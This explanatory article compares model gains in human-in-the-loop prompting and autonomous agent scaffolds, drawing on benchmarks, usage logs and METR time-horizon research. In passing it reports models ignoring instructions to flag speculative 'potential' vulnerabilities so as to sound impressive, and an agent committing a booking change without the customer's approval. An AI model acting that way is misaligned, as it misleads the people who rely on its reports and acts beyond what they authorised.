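# Human-in-the-loop prompting and programmatic agent scaffolding: why a model's gains can appear in one and not the other

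## Two ways of running a model, and how a gain can show in only one

People use large language models in two main ways. In interactive use, also called human-in-the-loop prompting, a person prompts the model, reads its output and steers it over several turns. In an autonomous run, a program runs the model from the task to a final answer without human input. This program, called a scaffold or harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules.

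A newer model can be much better than its predecessor in one of these settings and barely better in the other. Founders of AI companies have put a new model with better published scores into their product and seen almost no change. The reverse happens too. A model can be far ahead on an automated coding benchmark but lose most of that lead when a user gives it the requirements a bit at a time.

### One bug, fixed twice

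*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 Microsoft developers who worked on 33 open issues in open-source projects with Cursor Agent, an assistant inside a code editor. In a typical exchange the paper uses as an illustration, a developer pastes in a bug report. The agent searches the code, describes the problem and edits several places, and after another prompt it adds a test and runs it. The developer then reads the edits, notices that the agent has wrongly changed a function call, rejects that change and reviews the other five.

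The person reads and corrects the model's output and decides when to stop. In the study, the test for stopping was whether the participant would be happy to submit the fix to the project.

When an autonomous run gets the same bug report, the scaffold has to do all three jobs, and it does them mechanically. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to, the current directory, and finally the bug report. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the faulty file.

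If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the file, so the model may next request an edit, and then a run of the tests. If the tests fail, the scaffold appends the error text too. The loop can continue for hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once (its context window), so past a certain length Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

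At that point Codex gives control back to the user. In Bolin's example, the agent has added a diagram to a document. The user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with that reply at the end of the prompt. An autonomous run has no user to point out what is missing, so the model's final message ends the run unless the programmer wrote a rule for sending the model back to work. This happens even if the message is a question or the bug is still there. A run also ends when it runs out of budget. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, cut off each autonomous run at 600 turns or six hours and graded whatever state the machine was in.

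The two settings differ in whether a person is there when a turn ends, or is watching closely enough to interrupt one. Calling tools in a loop doesn't distinguish them, because Cursor Agent does that too.

### The four-cell table

Anyone who wants to know whether an upgrade helped in both settings needs four measurements: the older and the newer model, each in interactive use and in an autonomous run. Liu and colleagues ran 101 tasks both ways, so their results fill in the table. In the autonomous mode the model gets the complete specification at the start. In the interactive mode a simulated user (a second language model that plays the person, following a script) hands over the specification in pieces, makes corrections and changes its mind. The same verifier, a program that decides pass or fail, grades the result of both. These are the pass rates for two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek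 in a scaffold named Terminus-2:

| | Interactive use | Autonomous run |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Newer model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Gain | +16.9 points | +5.0 points |

The gain is the newer or stronger model's score minus the older or weaker model's score, with everything else held fixed. The interaction effect is the gain in interactive use minus the gain in autonomous runs, which here is 16.9 − 5.0 = +11.9 points. A positive number means the upgrade helped more when a real or simulated person took part.

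The +11.9 is weak evidence because it amounts to about twelve tasks out of 101 and changes with the scaffold. With the same two models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gains were 9.9 points interactive and 4.9 autonomous, for an interaction effect of +5.0. In Codex they were 7.9 and 9.9, for an effect of −2.0. Two engineers using different scaffolds could therefore test the same upgrade on the same tasks and disagree about which setting benefited more, even if both read their results correctly.

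*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in the other direction. It ran 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks once in the usual way, with every requirement stated up front, and again with a simulated user who starts vague and reveals the rest gradually. With every requirement up front, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.3% of tasks and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7%, a gain of 29.4 points. With the simulated user, they solved 18.8% and 26.7%, a gain of 7.9 points, so the interaction effect is −21.5 points. A team that moved from Sonnet to Opus because of the first gain, but revealed its requirements gradually, would get about a quarter of the improvement it expected.

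A claim that a model improved is therefore always about one column of the table. A launch announcement that reports an automated coding benchmark, for example, fills in the autonomous column but not the other. *IDRBench* (2026), which compares seven models writing research reports with and without asking a user clarifying questions, likewise concludes that autonomous performance alone does not reveal how well a model works interactively.

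Another weakness of the interactive column is that people often fill it in from their impressions of a model. *A Bear Case*, an essay of sceptical AI forecasts, argues that a developer can easily game such impressions by giving the model a more appealing personality. It speculates that this accounted for much of the affection for one updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That possibility is a good reason to use the same verifier in both columns.

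### Floors and ceilings

Some interaction effects come from the scale used to measure success, not from how people and models work together. Suppose an upgrade triples a model's odds of success on every task in every setting. The gain in percentage points still depends on the older model's pass rate. If the older model passes 50% of tasks, the newer one passes 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the older model passes 90%, the newer one passes about 96%, a gain of about 6 points. If the older model passes 2%, the newer one passes about 6%, a gain of about 4 points.

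The 90% case is a ceiling effect. The tasks in that setting are so easy that both models score near the top, which leaves the upgrade little room to raise the score. The 2% case is a floor effect, where the tasks are so hard that both models fail nearly all of them. Floor effects are a danger in autonomous runs because a model that completes nine tenths of a job and then breaks something gets the same zero as a model that never started.

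*ProSoftArena* (2026) benchmarks agents that operate professional software. On one level of its tasks, Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 6.7% of the time by itself and 66.7% when a human could take over the controls. The model could evidently do much of the work, but its autonomous score didn't show this. Human help raised Qwen2.5-VL's score more than that of the stronger model, GPT-5, so such help can also narrow the gap between two models and hide a gain.

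When that happens, the gain may appear as less effort for the user. *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer interventions. A table of pass rates alone would not show the drop in interventions.

Tests also reach their ceilings over time, and those that could tell models apart in 2025 often no longer can. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. According to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, the older version of that benchmark has mostly saturated.

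### A scanner that stopped improving

The best-known complaint about this is Dean Valentine's *On Recent AI Model Progress* (March 2025). Since June 2024, Valentine and three friends had been building a scanner that searches large codebases for security holes without supervision. Early on, they switched parts of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scores on their internal tests jumped at once. The scanner made fewer basic mistakes and described vulnerabilities better.

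After that, the large gains stopped: the next Claude version brought a minor improvement, and the one after it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, brought a smaller one. Nothing else they tried made a significant difference, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Public benchmark scores kept rising during this period. The scanner also kept improving, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering for that. Other founders in unrelated industries told him much the same thing.

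He considered whether the labs were cheating on their benchmarks, and guessed that this was partly true. The other explanations, from the post and the comments on its copy on the forum LessWrong, are more directly relevant to the four cells.

One possible explanation is that the internal tests hit a ceiling. Valentine says they began to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a commenter asked whether that explained the later flat results. The post gives no percentages, so nobody outside the company could check. Valentine added in the thread that the scanner levelled off below the standard of a human professional. If so, it could still have improved at the job, though the tests may have been unable to show it.

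Another possible cause is a scaffold tuned to an older model. If engineers spend months adjusting prompts for one model, they set an unnaturally high baseline for any successor they plug in without similar tuning. Commenters thought this especially likely for OpenAI's reasoning models, which METR had found to need quite different scaffolding. A commenter who built similar security tools had seen the same flat results but could not tell whether they came from the models or from how his team used them. He was unsure because it seemed clear in interactive use that these models needed different prompting, and his team had not yet made those changes in its pipeline.

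Valentine's favourite explanation was that the models had a habit of trying to sound impressive. His customers were overworked security engineers who wanted reports only of flaws that affected a live service. The scanner's prompts explained this, but the models followed the instruction sporadically. They kept reporting harmless code as "potential" problems, as if a developer had asked for comments in a chat window. Someone reading a chat can easily ignore such speculation, but the next step in a pipeline treats it as a finding, and somebody eventually receives an alert. A smarter model with the same habit could make things worse, because its false alarms would be harder to spot. The commenter with the similar tools had found a fix in the scaffold, which was to require an input that triggers the flaw, run it, and check that the program reaches the line in question.

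All of this is testimony from one company with private tests and from commenters who were mostly reporting impressions. It is also a less clean example than it first appears, because Valentine wrote that the new models had not made his developers noticeably better at finding bugs either. Taken at face value, his account implies a small gain in both ways of running the model, and the simplest reading is that the models of that winter were not much better at finding bugs.

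Models have improved greatly since then, at this job as much as any. When a reader later asked in the thread whether things had changed since Claude Opus 4.5, the reply was "Completely different." Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, made a similar remark that Willison (2026) quoted in April: AI-made security reports had recently gone from something of a joke to good reports of real problems. OpenAI now offers a security agent, and its *Codex Security now in research preview* identifies false positives and low-impact findings as the failing of most such tools. OpenAI's remedy includes automated validation of what the model finds. So Valentine's flat line doesn't predict how today's models will perform. It is still worth studying, because a team that sees a flat line today has to work out which of several causes is behind it.

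A gain may appear in only one setting for several reasons, and telling them apart takes experiments that change one part at a time. Errors may pile up over a long unattended run, where a person would have caught the first one. The scaffold may return too little information about a mistake for even a better model to repair it. A person may be supplying more than feedback, such as a requirement missing from the task description or a choice between two designs. The scaffold may lack a tool that the newer model could use, or require steps that only the older one needed. Prompts, budgets and settings may be left over from the older model and keep the newer one below its best, a shortfall known as an elicitation gap. The grader may be too coarse to register the difference, or the scores may be too close to its floor or ceiling. A gain that appears only in autonomous runs may come from training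 on fully specified tasks with automatic tests, which makes a model better at those tasks but not necessarily at working out what a user wants.

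## Measured differences between assisted and autonomous runs

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses two random samples of Anthropic's logs from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and the other contains a million records from its API, which customers' programs use to call the model. Because people type into Claude.ai and programs mostly drive the API, the samples appear to match the interactive and autonomous columns of the four-cell table.

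To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude read the transcripts and answer fixed questions about each one, such as whether the assistant completed the task and how long a person would have needed without AI. They then sorted the records by type of work, using O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, and plotted each type's success rate against its estimated human time.

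### 3.5 hours and 19 hours

In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the points crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the fitted line reaches 50% at about 19 hours. That figure is an extrapolation far from most of the data, since Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task involved 3.1 hours of human work.

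Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course at each one. This is plausible and fits the overall success rates of 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, but the two samples also differ in many ways besides the presence of a person.

Users chose the tasks in both samples, and people stop asking for things a model does badly, which raises the success rate on both platforms. API customers pick jobs that suit automation, while chat users pick jobs that benefit from going back and forth. Computer and mathematical work made up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai one. METR, by contrast, gives every model the same fixed set of tasks. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human about 2 hours. The API figure of 3.5 hours isn't far from that, but it doesn't measure the limit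 of an autonomous run, because it depends on which tasks users chose.

Each API record is a single prompt and a single response, not a full autonomous run. An agent fixing a bug may call the model a hundred times, and the sample may contain one call from the middle. If that call only opened the right file, a judge could reasonably mark the task as unfinished even though the agent later fixed the bug. A judge could also mark a task as finished because the agent's final message sounds confident, even though a test is failing. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the API column overstates or understates how often autonomous runs succeed.

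Claude also judged success from the text alone, without running anything. Anthropic's researchers compared its judgments with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and describe them as directionally accurate. However, Claude probably had better evidence for judging chats than API records, because a chat often includes the user's next message, which may be a thank-you or a complaint, and a single API record does not.

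Even on Claude.ai, 32% of conversations were directive, the researchers' term for those in which the user handed over a task and Claude completed it with little back-and-forth. On the API, the share was 64%.

The worst problem in measuring an upgrade is that users react to it. If people bring harder problems to a better model, the success rate could stay at 67% even though the model is far more useful. Appel and colleagues note that better models need not look better in their plot. Later data, if anything, make the problem look worse. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get successful responses, and that coding work was moving from Claude.ai to automated workflows on the API. The people and tasks in each column therefore change over time. The measurement method changes too, since Anthropic's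 *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a higher sampling rate and a new classifier. Comparing editions would not isolate the effect of a new model.

### The same tasks with and without a partner

Giving one model the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a partner, avoids these problems. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports an early result of this kind for a Microsoft research tool that lets a person and a team of agents plan a task and share a browser. The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files or running code and has one checkable answer per question. Running alone on GPT-4o, the system answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly. With a different simulated user, which had no plan but ran on a stronger model (OpenAI's o4-mini),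 it answered 42.6% correctly.

The system asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the first partner and 4.3% with the second, but these counts leave out some of the help. The partner also commented on the plan before each run and gave a final answer when the system produced none. The first partner supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions. The whole improvement was about 35 questions, so some of it may be the partner's own work. The agents ran on GPT-4o throughout, so these runs fill in one row of the four-cell table and don't measure gains from changing the model.

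Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, filled in five rows. Their benchmark has 397 tasks in six domains:

- Coding (115 tasks) and Research (30), where the agents write programs or research proposals.
- Telecom (100), Retail (94) and Airline (31), where they handle customer service with tools that change real records in a test database.
- Bargaining (27), where they negotiate a deal.

The five models are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each model attempted each task once per setting, and a run passed only if every part of the task passed. GPT-4.1 plays the user and grades the parts of the outcome that a program can't check.

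Wu and colleagues test three levels from a five-level scale of human involvement. Under A1, full automation, the agent isn't told that there is a user and has no way to contact one. Under A3, equal partnership, the user mostly waits to be asked, and the agent gets extra tools for asking a question, requesting comments on a draft or seeking approval for an action. When it calls one, the run pauses until the simulated user replies, and the reply goes into the agent's memory. Under A4, agent-assisted work, the user also volunteers a prepared piece of information at a fixed turn, and the prompt instructs the agent to give such messages high priority.

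In one airline task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest flight the next day. Under A1 the agent looks up the booking, keeps the original business cabin and commits the change without approval. It fails because the customer wanted economy. Under A3 the agent asks about the cabin and the flights, gets answers, asks permission to make the change and passes. Under A4 it also passes, but takes 50% more turns than under A3.

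Averaged over the five models, moving from A1 to A3 raised the pass rate by 8.4 percentage points and the Task Score, which gives partial credit, by 11.5. These averages weight the six domains equally, so the 27 bargaining tasks count as much as the 115 coding tasks. The benefit varied a lot between models. The pass rate rose by 16.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 13.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, and fell by 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

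The rescue rate is the share of tasks failed under A1 that succeed under A3. It averaged 28.1% for GPT-4.1, 22.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, 17.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.5% for Llama. The highest rate in any domain was GPT-4.1's 65.4% in Research. Rescue rates overstate the partner's benefit because they ignore tasks that a model solved alone but failed with the partner. In Airline, GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 7.7%, yet its pass rate fell from 16.1% to 9.7%. The percentages imply that the partner rescued two tasks, while GPT-4.1 failed four of the five it had solved alone. Some outcomes would also change if the model ran again without a partner, so crediting the whole rescue rate to the human requires comparing it with a second autonomous run.

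Two of the failures help explain why adding a user can do so little. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the Research tasks in either setting. Under A3 it delivered a proposal in 86.7% of them, but the judge found the proposals inadequate, and only 10.9% of the steps came from the user, the lowest share for any model in any domain. In Coding, the user supplied 41.4% of the steps with Llama, but the model produced something gradable in only 35.7% of tasks, and its pass rate stayed at 1.7%. In both cases the interactive and autonomous pass rates were the same, so pass rates alone don't show whether the model made little use of the user or often failed to produce gradable work.

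More user involvement raised pass rates further, but it also made the model fail some tasks it had been solving. Wu and colleagues ran A4 only with GPT-4.1, and only in Coding and Research, because the task descriptions there are complete enough for an agent to make a fair attempt alone. The pass rate in Coding was 39.1% under A1, 52.2% under A3 and 63.5% under A4. In Research it was 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%. Across both domains, moving from A3 to A4 gained 27 tasks and lost 13. Research alone gained eight and lost seven. An LLM judge attributed seven of the 13 losses to the user stepping in too early and six to redundant or distracting input. Since only GPT-4.1 ran under A4, these results can't show whether a better model would gain more or less from a more involved user.

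### Opposite effects in Research and Retail

The A1 and A3 results cover all five models, so they can fill in the four-cell table. GPT-4.1-mini serves here as the weaker model and GPT-4.1 as the stronger. Both are from 2025 and they differ in size, not generation, so the tables illustrate a pattern and say little about what models can do now. In Research, the pass rates were:

| Research (30 tasks) | With a partner (A3) | Autonomous run (A1) |
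|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-4.1) | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| Gain | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |

The interaction effect is about +20 points. A team that tested the two models only in autonomous runs would conclude that the bigger one was hardly worth paying for, and would be wrong if its staff worked alongside the model. In Retail, the same two models gave the opposite result:

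| Retail (94 tasks) | With a partner (A3) | Autonomous run (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 39.4% | 10.6% |
| Stronger model (GPT-4.1) | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Gain | +3.2 points | +23.4 points |

The effect here is about −20. The stronger model's pass rate is more than three times the weaker model's when each runs alone, but the two rates are nearly equal when each model works with a partner.

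The two effects are the same size, but the Retail one is more convincing. Both rest on one run per task, and Research has only 30 tasks, but the main reason is a floor effect in Research, where both models pass almost no tasks alone. Comparing odds (the ratio of passes to failures) avoids this problem. GPT-4.1's odds of passing were about 2.2 times GPT-4.1-mini's alone and 3 times with a partner, a much smaller change than the growth in its pass-rate lead from 6.6 to 26.7 points. The Task Score, which gives partial credit, also shows a smaller effect of about +5, with GPT-4.1 leading by 14.0 points alone and 19.3 with a partner. Much of the +20 therefore seems to come from all-or-nothing grading, since both models did a fair part of the work alone but very rarely all of it.

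The effect in Retail doesn't shrink in this way. GPT-4.1's odds of solving a task were about 4.3 times GPT-4.1-mini's when the models worked alone, but only 1.1 times with a partner. Its lead on Task Score fell from 23.6 points to 3.9, again an effect of almost −20. The rescue rates imply that, with a partner, GPT-4.1-mini solved 30 of the 84 tasks it had failed alone and failed 3 of the 10 it had solved, a net gain of 27 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 16 of the 62 it had failed and failed 8 of the 32 it had solved, a net gain of 8.

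It is less clear why the partner helps the weaker model so much more. Wu and colleagues point out that the user holds key information about the problem in the three customer-service domains, so an agent under A1 has incomplete information. Perhaps GPT-4.1 was better at inferring from the order records what the customer would have told it, a skill that matters little once the agent can ask the customer. If so, the Retail autonomous column would measure how well a model works without its customer, rather than how well it completes fully specified tasks. That ability would matter to an operator who wants to clear a queue of half-completed order forms overnight, but not to a support desk with live customers.

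In the other four domains, the interaction effect between the same two models was −12.9 points in Airline, +1.0 in Telecom, +5.3 in Coding and +25.9 in Bargaining. Bargaining has the largest effect of all, but autonomous runs are least meaningful there because the task isn't well defined without someone to negotiate with. The average effect over the six domains is +3.2, which on its own would suggest that the setting barely matters. The Coding result is probably the most trustworthy, because that domain has the most tasks and a complete specification under A1. Its +5.3 points amount to six tasks out of 115.

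Coding has a clearer example of a lead disappearing, between two models from different companies. Working alone, GPT-4.1 passed 39.1% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 26.1%. With a partner, both passed 52.2%.

GPT-4.1 simulated all of these partners, and real users may behave differently, although the benefit of having a partner kept its sign when Wu and colleagues used other models as the user on 60 of the tasks. In the GPT-4.1 rows, the same model is also the agent and does much of the judging. If a model understands its own questions more easily or favors its own proposals, the stronger model's scores with a partner would be slightly too high. That would overstate the Research effect and understate the Retail one.

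### Newer models and real people

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have given an older and a newer generation of model to real people, run both models alone on the same tasks, and graded everything with one verifier. The closest controlled study, the DeepSeek comparison by Liu and colleagues, compares an older and a newer generation but simulates the person. Two studies from October 2026 use real people, but each is missing a different part of the full comparison.

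In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an older and a newer model from Cohere, Command R and Command A+, along with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. The task is a small maze with two game pieces, one for the model and one for a person, and the pair wins when either piece reaches the target. Only one piece moves per turn. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own piece. Each turn, the model decides whether to move its own piece, tell the person which way to go or leave the move to them.

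Working alone, Command R finished 22% of the mazes within the ten-turn limit. Command A+ finished all of them, a gain of 78 percentage points that put it at the ceiling with GPT 5.6 Sol, which finished every maze by the shortest path. In runs with people, Li and colleagues mainly measured who took the first move. Command A+ involved the person on 77.5% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, but on only 2.5% when the two routes were equal. Command R made no such distinction, directing the person to move on roughly 60 to 65% of turns over whole games, whichever piece was closer.

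The experiment is tiny, with four of the paper's authors as the human players, and the paper treats its comparisons as descriptive. The newer model used its partner less often when there was nothing to gain, which was the right choice because it could solve the maze alone. Claude Sonnet 4 also left its partner mostly unused in the Research tasks of HAS-Bench, but there it was a mistake. How often a model involves a person therefore can't measure the gain by itself. The autonomous score is needed to distinguish a model that doesn't need help from one that should have used it.

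*Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) covers much more realistic work and many more people. The study recorded more than 115 hours of video of 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, as they used Claude on problems from their own jobs. It also collected the participants' ratings. *Kolab* argues that strong scores on autonomous benchmarks don't imply effective collaboration, which is a fair criticism of those benchmarks. But each professional brought their own problem and worked on it with Claude as the main assistant, so the recordings can't show how an older or newer model would have done, or how far Claude would have got alone.

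Their data can still help anyone planning the missing experiment decide what to record. Participants rated their satisfaction with the collaboration 4 or 5 out of 5 in 84.6% of sessions, and they rated the quality of the output about as highly. Scores that high leave a better model almost no room to show a gain. There is more room in what people did with the output. Of the 692 pieces of AI output that the annotators tracked, the professionals used 65.9% as they were, changed 19.1% before using them and rejected 15.0%. A newer model could considerably reduce the changes and rejections without moving the satisfaction rating.

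## How errors add up over many steps, and what correction changes

A gain can appear in one column of the four-cell table and not the other partly because small error rates compound over the many steps of a long task. A person who repairs some of the errors slows the compounding.

Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. If errors on different steps are independent, an autonomous run succeeds with probability

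(1 − e)^n

Now add a person who catches and repairs a share c of the errors. A step then ruins the task only if the model gets it wrong and the person misses it, which happens with probability e(1 − c). The success rate in interactive use is

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

Take a task of 100 steps and a person who catches 80% of the errors, and consider two upgrades that each halve the error rate:

| Error rate per step | Interactive use | Autonomous run | Interaction effect |
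|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 13% → 37% | about 0% → 0.6% | +23 points |
| Falls from 1% to 0.5% | 82% → 90% | 37% → 61% | −15 points |

Anyone working alongside the model will easily notice the first upgrade, but a team that runs it unattended won't. The second upgrade improves the unattended pipeline a lot, though someone working with the model may hardly notice it.

Catching 80% of the errors has the same effect as cutting the model's error rate to a fifth, so interactive use at a 5% error rate and autonomous runs at a 1% error rate both succeed 37% of the time. If each new generation of models halved the error rate, autonomous runs would trail interactive use by a little over two generations. In both settings, halving the error rate raises the success rate to roughly its square root, so the gain in percentage points is largest when success goes from 25% to 50%. In this example,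 that happens when the older model's error rate is about 7% for interactive use and about 1.4% for autonomous runs. Halving the error rate helps interactive use more if the older model's error rate is above about 2.8%, and autonomous runs more if it is below that.

With the same person's help, the model can also handle tasks about five times as long. At a 1% error rate, its chance of success drops to one half after 69 steps without help and after 346 with it. The 3.5 and 19 hours in Anthropic's logs differ by about the same factor, but those samples differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

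### Pass/fail and partial credit

The 0.6% in the first row is due as much to all-or-nothing scoring as to the model. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, both models would probably score zero in autonomous runs, even though the older model completes an average of 9 steps before its first error and the newer one 19. If a grader split each task into ten parts of ten steps and marked each separately, the older model would average 35% and the newer one 60%, provided that an error in one part didn't affect the others.

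In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Pass/fail scoring would give all six models zero, so the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index would score the same as the other four.

METR has tried a graded measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget up to which an AI achieves a given improvement more cheaply than a human does (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a contest in which volunteers had already made a lot of progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 found a speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%. All of them would have failed a test that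 required a 5% speedup.

Partial credit shows that a model has improved, but not that the result is usable. A database migration that is 90% complete may be worse than none. In an autonomous run, the partial score is best read as an estimate of how much work is left for a person, so it can reveal a gain that users will notice before the pass rate rises.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The formulas assume that every step is equally risky. Most of the evidence on this comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays experts to complete each task, to measure how long it takes a human, and then runs the model on it, typically six times. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the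 tasks are, in human time, not how long the model can work unattended.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) originally estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that the time horizon had been doubling every 207 days. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift each horizon by a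 factor of 2.3. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's original data fit a constant rate of failure per minute of human time. This is the first formula with minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests the same formula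 on a set of mathematical programming problems, and treats it as a null model because many of those problems depend on one correct insight rather than a long chain of steps.

A constant error rate implies that the 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whatever the half-life. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Success therefore drops faster on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones, than a constant error rate predicts.

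In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve whose extra parameter, k, lets the failure rate change over time. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and was 0.37 for the human testers. This curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

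If the failure rate fell during a task, a supervisor should watch the start of a run closely and relax later. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks of every length fail at a constant rate of 0.1% per minute and the other half at a constant 5%. Average success is 49% at one hour and 44% at two. The second hour looks far safer than the first because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the end of the first hour, leaving mostly easy ones.

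Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, the chance of two runs both succeeding would be the square of that chance. If each task were either always or never solvable, two runs would both succeed as often as one does. The data are closer to the second pattern. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which observes that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, against about 60% if the runs were independent.

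Using this agreement between runs, Zhao found no model for which METR's data showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the estimates suggested a rising rate. That result weakened in the newer release and vanished there when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. It also rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Even if the result held, it could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, many times each.

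Two studies of agent reliability favour a rising failure rate, but their evidence is weaker. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. Across all ten models, however, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the fall to about 34% that a constant rate predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the failure rate accelerates, but its projections are hard to reconcile with the formula. It combines an average reliability of 61% per step with what it calls the geometric law and gets 42% success after 8 steps, whereas 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%.

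The formula better describes the effect of an upgrade at a fixed task length. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success of its agents on internal research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. Halving the per-step error rate would raise success to roughly its square root, which is 48% for the shorter tasks and 36% for the longer ones, so both rises are about what halving would produce. The formula does worse across lengths. Doubling the length should have cut October's 46% to 21%, but the figure was 35%, which is again consistent with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The tasks also came from real work, so they may have changed between March and October.

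An error rate also depends on the kind of work, not just the model. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview with company data from real work, where agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows a project may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's testers need. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

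Differences between tasks are probably the departure from the formula that matters most for the four-cell table. An upgrade may move a task straight from never solved to always solved. A person who only catches slips can't help with a task that is beyond the model's ability. But six failures in six runs don't prove that a task is beyond it. A model with a 10% error rate per step would also fail a 100-step task almost every time, and the person in the worked example would still rescue 13% of its attempts.

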